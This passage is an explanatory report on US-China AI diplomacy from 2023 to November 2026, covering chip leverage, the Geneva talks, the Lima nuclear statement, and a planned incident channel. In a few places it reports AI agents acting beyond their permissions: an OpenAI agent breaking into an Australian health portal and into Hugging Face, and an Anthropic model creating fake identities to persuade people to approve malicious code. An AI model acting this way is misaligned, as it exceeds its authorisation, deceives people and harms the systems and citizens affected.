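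China is already under this kind of pressure. The think tank IFP argues that controls on chipmaking equipment by the United States and its allies prevent Huawei and other Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the share could be around 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, most of which come from South Korea.

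Using the same leverage against Washington would be much harder. Taiwan depends on American weapons and support against China, so a threat to cut off American companies would hardly be credible. TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, which Taiwan's government could not easily close. The Netherlands and South Korea are American allies too. These countries can help the United States slow China, or refuse to help, but they probably can't force both to slow down.

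Taiwan's importance also makes the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition over AI would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, which gives China an additional reason to avoid such a crisis.

### Laws that already apply

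Governments also limit AI companies without waiting for a deal. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It applies to American and Chinese companies that sell these models in the EU, with fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This disproves the claim that a limit can work only if the United States and China both accept it.

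But the Act sets conditions for models sold in Europe and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop the next one. A company that found the rules too strict could delay its European release and keep training in Texas. Europe has few AI chips, so its influence comes from its customers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of world AI compute at about 5% in 2031. European law can therefore make models safer without making the United States or China slow down.

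### What a slowdown might cost

Some people oppose a slowdown even if both countries would accept one, because better AI could speed up medical research and each year of delay might lead to more deaths. The argument has some merit, but it applies mainly to future models. Hospitals could keep using the systems they already have, and the UN panel found that a shortage of trained staff and working clinics often matters more than the technology.

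The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If a one-year slowdown caused a million deaths by delaying medical advances, it would still save lives on average as long as it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a slowdown that produced no useful safety research would delay medical advances without reducing the risk.

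The risk to security is more immediate. AISI points out that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can download models with similar hacking abilities. Defenders would have less time if American companies slowed down and the developers of open models did not. Chinese companies publish the leading open models, which is a good reason to want China in the agreement.

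### Why the two might not be enough

Even if a long slowdown needs both countries, their agreement might not be enough. Based on figures from Epoch AI and Stanford, the rest of the world has roughly 18% of AI compute, or about three million H100-equivalents. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could, in a month, reach the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 operations. The chips are spread among many owners in many countries, including some American companies that the US government could restrict. But a determined state could gather enough chips and hire researchers whose employers had slowed down.

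A third country might not need as many chips as the largest companies. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has almost 90 times fewer parameters than SpaceXAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. Its developers achieved this largely by choosing their training data more carefully. If such methods keep improving, a two-country limit would give other states more and more opportunity to catch up.

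More competitors would also make the limit harder to keep. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional countries to make a stable pause less likely. France already wants every region to have its own models. The United States and China could respond by inviting other countries to join, or by jointly denying chips to those that refused.

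They would have no similar remedy for models that developers had already published, so an agreement could only stop future releases. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from a published model and run it on private computers where nobody can monitor it.

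## US-China talks on AI from 2023 to the Beijing summit of May 2026

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI well before Trump and Xi took up the subject. Between November 2023 and May 2026, the two governments held one official meeting devoted to AI and agreed on one specific principle, about nuclear weapons.

### The agreement to talk at Woodside

President Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed to hold government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). China announced the same agreement in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result and noted that the form and content of the talks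 remained unclear.

Before the summit, academics, business leaders and other experts from the two countries had been meeting in unofficial talks, which diplomats call "Track 2" dialogues. A participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that without these talks, AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's results, because officials had to become comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders.

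Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, saw a need for some cooperation. But he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

### Why Geneva achieved little

The official talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with about nine people on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

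Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

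The two governments' public accounts support this description. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes a protest against American restrictions and a call for the UN to lead on global rules. Neither mentions an agreement or a date for a second meeting.

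Besides diplomats, China sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator. The two leaders of the American delegation were policy officials, so the contrast between experts and diplomats was not clear-cut. The bigger problem was that the two sides had come for different purposes, and better-qualified delegates might not have changed that. Sullivan said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". With American chip controls already in force, a discussion of the dangers of advanced AI could easily look like part of the same effort to limit China's capabilities.

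Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, admits that the Geneva talks produced no significant results. He says the two sides identified some areas of risk that needed more work, but doesn't name them.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same wording in its English account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI.

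The statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, which is narrower than some descriptions suggest. The Los Angeles Times, for example, reports that the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either military could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, interpret the warnings and recommend a response, all of which might sway a president who has minutes to decide. The statement is also not legally binding and includes no way to verify compliance.

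Even this took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so accepting it would separate Beijing's position from Moscow's. A few months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a text on the same subject at a conference in Seoul. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, but he wouldn't speculate about China's reasons.

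It probably helped that the promise required little of either government. Sullivan told the reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons. The promise didn't slow down any company or relax any export control. Verification was also less important than usual, because a country that secretly let AI launch its missiles would endanger itself. A limit on training frontier models would have none of these advantages.

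### The lapse in 2025

When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Trump would keep the agreement, he said he had no assurances. He later urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. The second round of talks never reached the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that for most of the following year, the two governments' AI negotiations were mainly about chips and computing power.

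Sullivan is not a neutral judge of his successors, and the Geneva talks had given them little reason to resume discussions quickly. Experts kept meeting unofficially, including in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### Why Washington changed its mind

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown security flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. According to Geopolitechs, Mythos might also be able to turn such flaws into working attacks quickly. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to strengthen their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander write that none of these organisations were Chinese and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

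The announcement alarmed the US Treasury in particular. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, met the heads of America's biggest banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses and then recommended within the administration that the government review future models before release. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing.

Geopolitechs gives two reasons why Mythos made China's cooperation more valuable. If the United States restricted access to such models and China didn't, terrorists and criminals could get equivalent ones from China. And if Washington delayed American models for safety reviews, Chinese developers would have time to catch up. Amodei thought they might be only 6 to 12 months behind Mythos. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, said in the week of the summit that there was "almost no support"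 among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance with China.

The alarm in Beijing is harder to document. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He seems to have meant despair at falling behind rather than fear of the technology. But China had a practical reason to worry, because American organisations could use Mythos to find their own weaknesses while Chinese organisations were excluded.

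On 13 May, the day Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, also raised safety concerns in an essay that used Mythos to illustrate how fast AI's capabilities were advancing. The think tank warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

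### Chinese work on extreme risks

Singer expected new talks to go better than those in Geneva because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. His main example was Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

Some influential people in China were also asking for cooperation. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, asked for cooperation at the Munich Security Conference, where she spoke about catastrophic risks from AI. Just before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

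Concordia AI collected more specific suggestions by Chinese academics. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as comparing safety tests, rehearsing AI emergencies and setting up a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and agreeing on more detailed rules. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

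Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging test methods and incident reports, but only on equal terms. She said China would not accept being drawn into rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

None of these academics speaks for the government, and there is little evidence of a wider change. One laboratory's tests reveal little about how China's commercial developers behave, and a developer can release a model even after finding a dangerous ability in it. Geopolitechs, whose writer has attended some of the unofficial talks, found that Chinese officials and companies still mostly associated AI safety with existing problems such as unlawful content, copyright and American chip restrictions. Some Chinese experts also asked why the United States, which has no federal AI law, should lead the discussion.

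The Americans who dealt with Beijing disagree about how well Chinese leaders understood the risks of AI. Sullivan thinks the leaders were less focused on building AI with human-level general abilities, so the danger of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Remler doubts this. He believes China is behind because it lacks computing power, and is sceptical that its leaders were ever ignorant of the risks. If he is right, the Chinese delegates in Geneva may have taken the American concerns more seriously than they admitted.

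### What the Beijing summit agreed

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first to China by an American president since 2017. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He meant criminals and terrorists who might use a model like Mythos to attack the financial system.

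Bessent also said he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He wanted to put "U.S. values" into the best practices and then "roll those out to the world". This was very close to what Cai had said China would not accept.

On his way home, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026)). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

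Both governments therefore confirmed only an agreement to talk, much like the one at Woodside. The protocol was what Bessent said he expected the talks to produce.

Non-state actors were a sensible place to begin, because keeping powerful models away from terrorists need not weaken either country's army or slow its developers. But most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so terrorists can download them. If Bessent meant the protocol literally, China would have to stop publishing its most capable models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to do so as an attempt to hold back its industry. They also point out that the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open models.

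Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Trump first told reporters that he and Xi hadn't discussed chips, then said they had. Bessent, who was expected to lead the American side in the AI talks, said he knew nothing about the approvals, so the approvals were probably not a concession in return for the talks. As of 25 May, Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips, according to Fudan University.

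### From May to September

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm this, and the start seems to have been delayed. On 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing who should attend the first meeting. They mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, and worried that this would make the meeting too political. They wanted both governments to send technical experts as well as senior officials.

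The choice of Bessent prompted a similar complaint. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* says the Treasury is suited to negotiating tariffs and currencies, and warns that the United States may be repeating China's mistake in Geneva. Bessent had the authority to negotiate and a strong interest in the threat to banks, but he would need specialists with him to discuss how to test a model.

Both governments also had reasons to keep some distance. On 5 June the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and pointed to the conference China would host in Shanghai in July (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). A deal with Washington alone could make it harder for Beijing to present itself as the voice of developing countries. A week later, Washington issued the export control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable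 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington could thus protect American models without China's help, though it had no such control over Chinese ones.

Several websites describe a signed US-China safety pact or a "Geneva framework" from these months, but these claims are unproven. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement of 19 May refers only to a dialogue. In July, specialists were still debating who should attend the dialogue's first meeting, which would be hard to reconcile with a signed pact. The unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua talks may have caused some of the confusion, because a 1 July podcast about them was called *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026).

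Officials may have met privately later in the summer. By the time Xi left for Washington in September, the two sides were discussing a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

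## The Washington summit of September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

The channel was first proposed during trade talks in New York on 19 and 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to prepare for Xi's visit. They spent much of the time on tariffs and a new Board of Trade. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had also proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He said he wanted more openness between the world's two leading AI powers.

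These seem to have been the official AI talks that the presidents agreed to in May. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The ministry was presumably not counting the Geneva meeting of 2024.

Trump still had to approve the proposal, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility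 to keep AI "always under human control".

A warning channel need not restrain American developers, so Trump's public rejection of guardrails can be reconciled with his officials' private diplomacy, although Roytburg sees a mismatch between them. Xi did not confirm Trump's account of China's position, but he did not publicly ask for a slowdown either.

By Friday afternoon, 25 September, the summit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without an AI agreement. The White House published its list of results shortly before midnight, and China published its own the next day.

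### Two texts and two names

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses "AI" instead of "SI" throughout. It lists the dialogue and the channel together as the seventh of eight results.

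Apart from the name, the two statements differ only slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese ministry wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in" November. Both governments announced only an agreement to set up the incident channel, and neither claimed that it was already working.

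The name for the technology caused more trouble. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would say only that Beijing "respects the US side's wording". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that on 28 September another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Neither spokesperson adopted the US term, so the White House probably overstated what Xi had accepted.

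For now the disagreement is mostly symbolic, because Trump's executive order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. If Washington later reserved the term for unusually capable systems, Beijing might expect a warning about an ordinary agent that Washington thought the channel didn't cover. A shared definition of an incident would prevent this, but the White House didn't provide one, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

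Trump said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI and had mostly talked about the new name, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The Vietnamese site was relaying RT, a Russian state broadcaster, so the account is third-hand. Trump also reportedly said that the United States was so far ahead that it would not share its advances with China.

The two governments also describe the purpose of the dialogue differently. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI and said the UN should have the central role in governing the technology. After the summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated his warning that dialogue must not turn into global governance. The governments agree more on misuse. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to prevent it together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to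 new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

Nothing the two governments agreed to in Washington slows AI development. They did not promise to delay a model, limit its training or test it before release. Even the "communication channel" is weaker, at least on paper, than the "notification mechanism" Bessent had proposed. His term implies that each side will tell the other about certain events, while a channel only gives them a way to do so.

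### How a warning would travel

A government often can't warn anyone about an AI incident until a company has told it what happened. The channel would therefore depend on four successive steps. As far as the public record shows, there were still no rules for most of them on 4 December.

| Step | What has to be settled | Public rule by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| A company reports the incident to its own government | Which events to report, how quickly and to which agency | China has a reporting requirement; the United States has no general federal one |
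| The government judges how serious it is | A threshold that both countries apply | No agreed threshold |
| A named office sends a notice | Which office, how soon, and what the notice contains | No office named and no format |
| The other government replies | Who answers, how soon, and what questions it may ask | No deadline and no duty to reply |

The first step is further along in China. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A California law has since required large developers to report the most serious incidents to a state emergency office. But the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to the state rather than the White House. Washington could therefore promise in good faith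 to warn Beijing about incidents and still not know when one had happened.

Paul Triolo, a China and technology consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal that Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argues against waiting for those systems to mature, because AI is advancing quickly and a channel takes time to build. Both points are reasonable, since the governments can set up the channel now but may have little to share through it until companies have to report.

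### What would count as an incident

Specialists have quite different views of the threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh propose that an incident must endanger life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

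The choice would greatly affect how often anyone used the channel. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, but might not have met the other two. A case from August is even harder to classify. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. This required no urgent large-scale response, but most governments would probably want to know if a foreign model did it to their citizens.

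A low threshold would produce more warnings, each of which might embarrass a company or reveal a weakness. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused until something terrible happened, and the officials at each end would get no practice. Elmgren and Koh try to avoid this by adding regular exchanges outside emergencies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes sharing safety information continuously from formally reporting a particular event.

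Deliberate attacks are another difficulty. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and intentional attacks that use AI. Elmgren and Koh would include attacks by criminals or terrorists but use other channels for attacks clearly carried out by a state. This seems sensible, since a government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to report it on a safety line.

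### Who would send the notice, and who would answer

Bessent negotiated the channel, but his Treasury Department may not be the best agency to run it. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already operates a centre for exchanging messages about nuclear weapons, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier developers and has agreements to test their models before release. In China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and reviews models before they reach the public. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead, so that warnings reach technical experts sooner.

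They want civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to break down when relations are bad. Some incidents would still have to go straight to both countries' leaders, who Sisson says should hear quickly about any that affect the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also published by IAPS, proposes making the notices part of a regular dialogue between officials. They would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, write the notification procedure, and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, on both the civilian and military sides.

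The reviews might be the most useful part because, unlike an emergency notice, they can establish why something went wrong and whether it might happen again. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the summit, warned that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process". The September texts contain a channel and a date for another meeting, so the warning still applies.

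Besides confirming receipt, the country receiving the warning could describe what its own defenders were seeing, ask how to stop the agent, and say that it did not regard the event as an attack. But it would have to avoid revealing too much about its networks, and the sender would have the same concern about its models. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts and leave out arguments about blame. Neither side would be required to send a warning or answer one.

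### The Australian portal

One incident from 2026 shows where delays occur. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in. The public learned of it only the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House.

If the portal had been Chinese and the channel had been in place, at least the first six weeks might have passed the same way. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so neither it nor the US government could have warned anybody.

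The channel might have saved time after that. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it discovered the break-in. If American law had given the company three days to inform Washington, and Washington had taken two more to decide whether to tell Beijing, Beijing would have known within a week of the discovery. But the September agreement sets no such deadlines, and Washington would have had to decide that the break-in was serious enough to report through the channel. It would have met Triolo's test, but under Chan's or IAPS's, officials might reasonably have kept it for a routine meeting.

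The larger difference is how China might have interpreted the break-in. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could tell its government directly. Chinese investigators who found an American company's agent inside a government health database in July might well have suspected American spies. With a channel, Beijing could have asked Washington about it before drawing conclusions. Washington could then have asked OpenAI to search its records, and the company might have discovered its mistake weeks earlier. In a case like this, the ability to ask could be more useful than a promise to send warnings, because it doesn't depend on the company noticing first.

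The answer would still have helped only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered a break-in could also blame a runaway agent. OpenAI could have supported its account with the agent's traces, but Washington might have refused to let Chinese officials see them.

### The hotline of 1963 and the calls China didn't answer

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original hotline carried written messages by teletype. The two governments agreed to build it in June 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. An annex to their agreement specified the equipment and the routes, and operators tested the line every hour.

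During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, letting one side explain an alarming event before the other misreads it. Johnson could give an explanation because he knew where his aircraft were going, but a president asked about a rogue AI agent might have to call a company that doesn't know what the agent is doing either.

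Experience with China is less encouraging. Elmgren and Koh point out that American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

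The first two cases are especially relevant to AI because in both, Washington wanted to explain quickly that it had not meant to cause harm, which is the main reason to have an incident channel. It said it had bombed the embassy by mistake, and it regarded the collision as an accident. China may have stayed silent because its leaders were angry or had not yet decided what to say. An unintended AI incident that killed people could provoke the same reaction.

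The IAPS proposals try to reduce this risk through civilian offices and routine contact. Godek and Elmgren use as their model a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea, and argue that narrow, regular talks can last. But China cancelled those meetings after Pelosi's trip, and they did not resume until 2024. Written notices would have an advantage over telephone calls because the recipient can read them without answering.

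The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A military channel might suit some AI incidents better than a civilian one. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* describes a scenario in which an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China's that the system's behaviour was unintended. The September texts don't specify whether such a warning should go through the AI channel, the military one or both.

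### How much the agreement was worth

Most published assessments treat the agreement as a modest but useful first step. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. This would improve on Geneva, where the two sides could hardly agree on what to discuss.

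China may also want the channel for its own reasons. Elmgren and Koh note that its 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has spoken of technology getting out of control. They had worried that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part. Looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg, but the Chinese list of results doesn't mention chips. China seems to have accepted the channel without getting looser controls, though the two governments may have reached a private understanding.

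Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. His view fits how little the two governments asked of each other. They might still agree on more if a serious incident or a change in the race altered what each is willing to accept.

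The channel could also become a substitute for limits. Both presidents can now say that they are dealing with the dangers of AI, while their companies build more powerful models as quickly as before. Warnings come after something has gone wrong, which will be too late if the accident is bad enough. This is a good reason not to rely on the channel, but hardly a reason to do without it, because a government that wanted a slowdown would still need a way to report accidents.

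Less than two months after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. So the hotline did not prevent arms control, but it didn't slow the arms race either. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

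## The Shenzhen summit of November 2026: joint guardrails and human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC). Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the meeting to advance the new AI dialogue. In that dialogue, the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents that the presidents had agreed on in September.

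Testing before release was the new item. The September texts had promised only to discuss risks and benefits. An exchange of best practices would get the two governments talking about what a developer must do before releasing a system, although it would not oblige anyone to test a model or hold back one that failed. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, considers developers' duties before release the right subject for the next talks.

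EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a state-media commentary account, reported that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Neither the September texts nor Bessent's speech proposes consequences for failing to report.

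Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who was also interviewed for the account, thought Washington might move slowly but that California could try cooperation first. A US state can't make a treaty with China, but its officials could compare reporting rules and test methods with Chinese officials.

### What the written texts contain

China's written record of the Shenzhen meeting is the most detailed. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Trump's part is shorter. He wanted to expand cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, whose report closely follows the Chinese account.

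Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan concerns the relationship as a whole. The sentence about human control gives only Xi's view of what the two countries should do, so the text doesn't show that Trump accepted it.

Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, while Trump was resisting curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The phrase "under human control" could fit nearly any policy. It could mean that engineers can switch off a model, that the state supervises its companies, or that a soldier decides when a weapon fires. A government could promise all three without slowing its development of more capable models.

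The meeting's two most widely reported results, the "joint guardrails" and the understanding on military decisions, come from remarks that Trump and Bessent made on 20 November, after returning to the United States. VOA reported that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

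### From "globalist regulation" to "joint guardrails"

Before meeting Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He said he would not allow rules that destroyed its "tremendous potential", and called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that required care. On the day of the meeting, Fox News reported that Trump had said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

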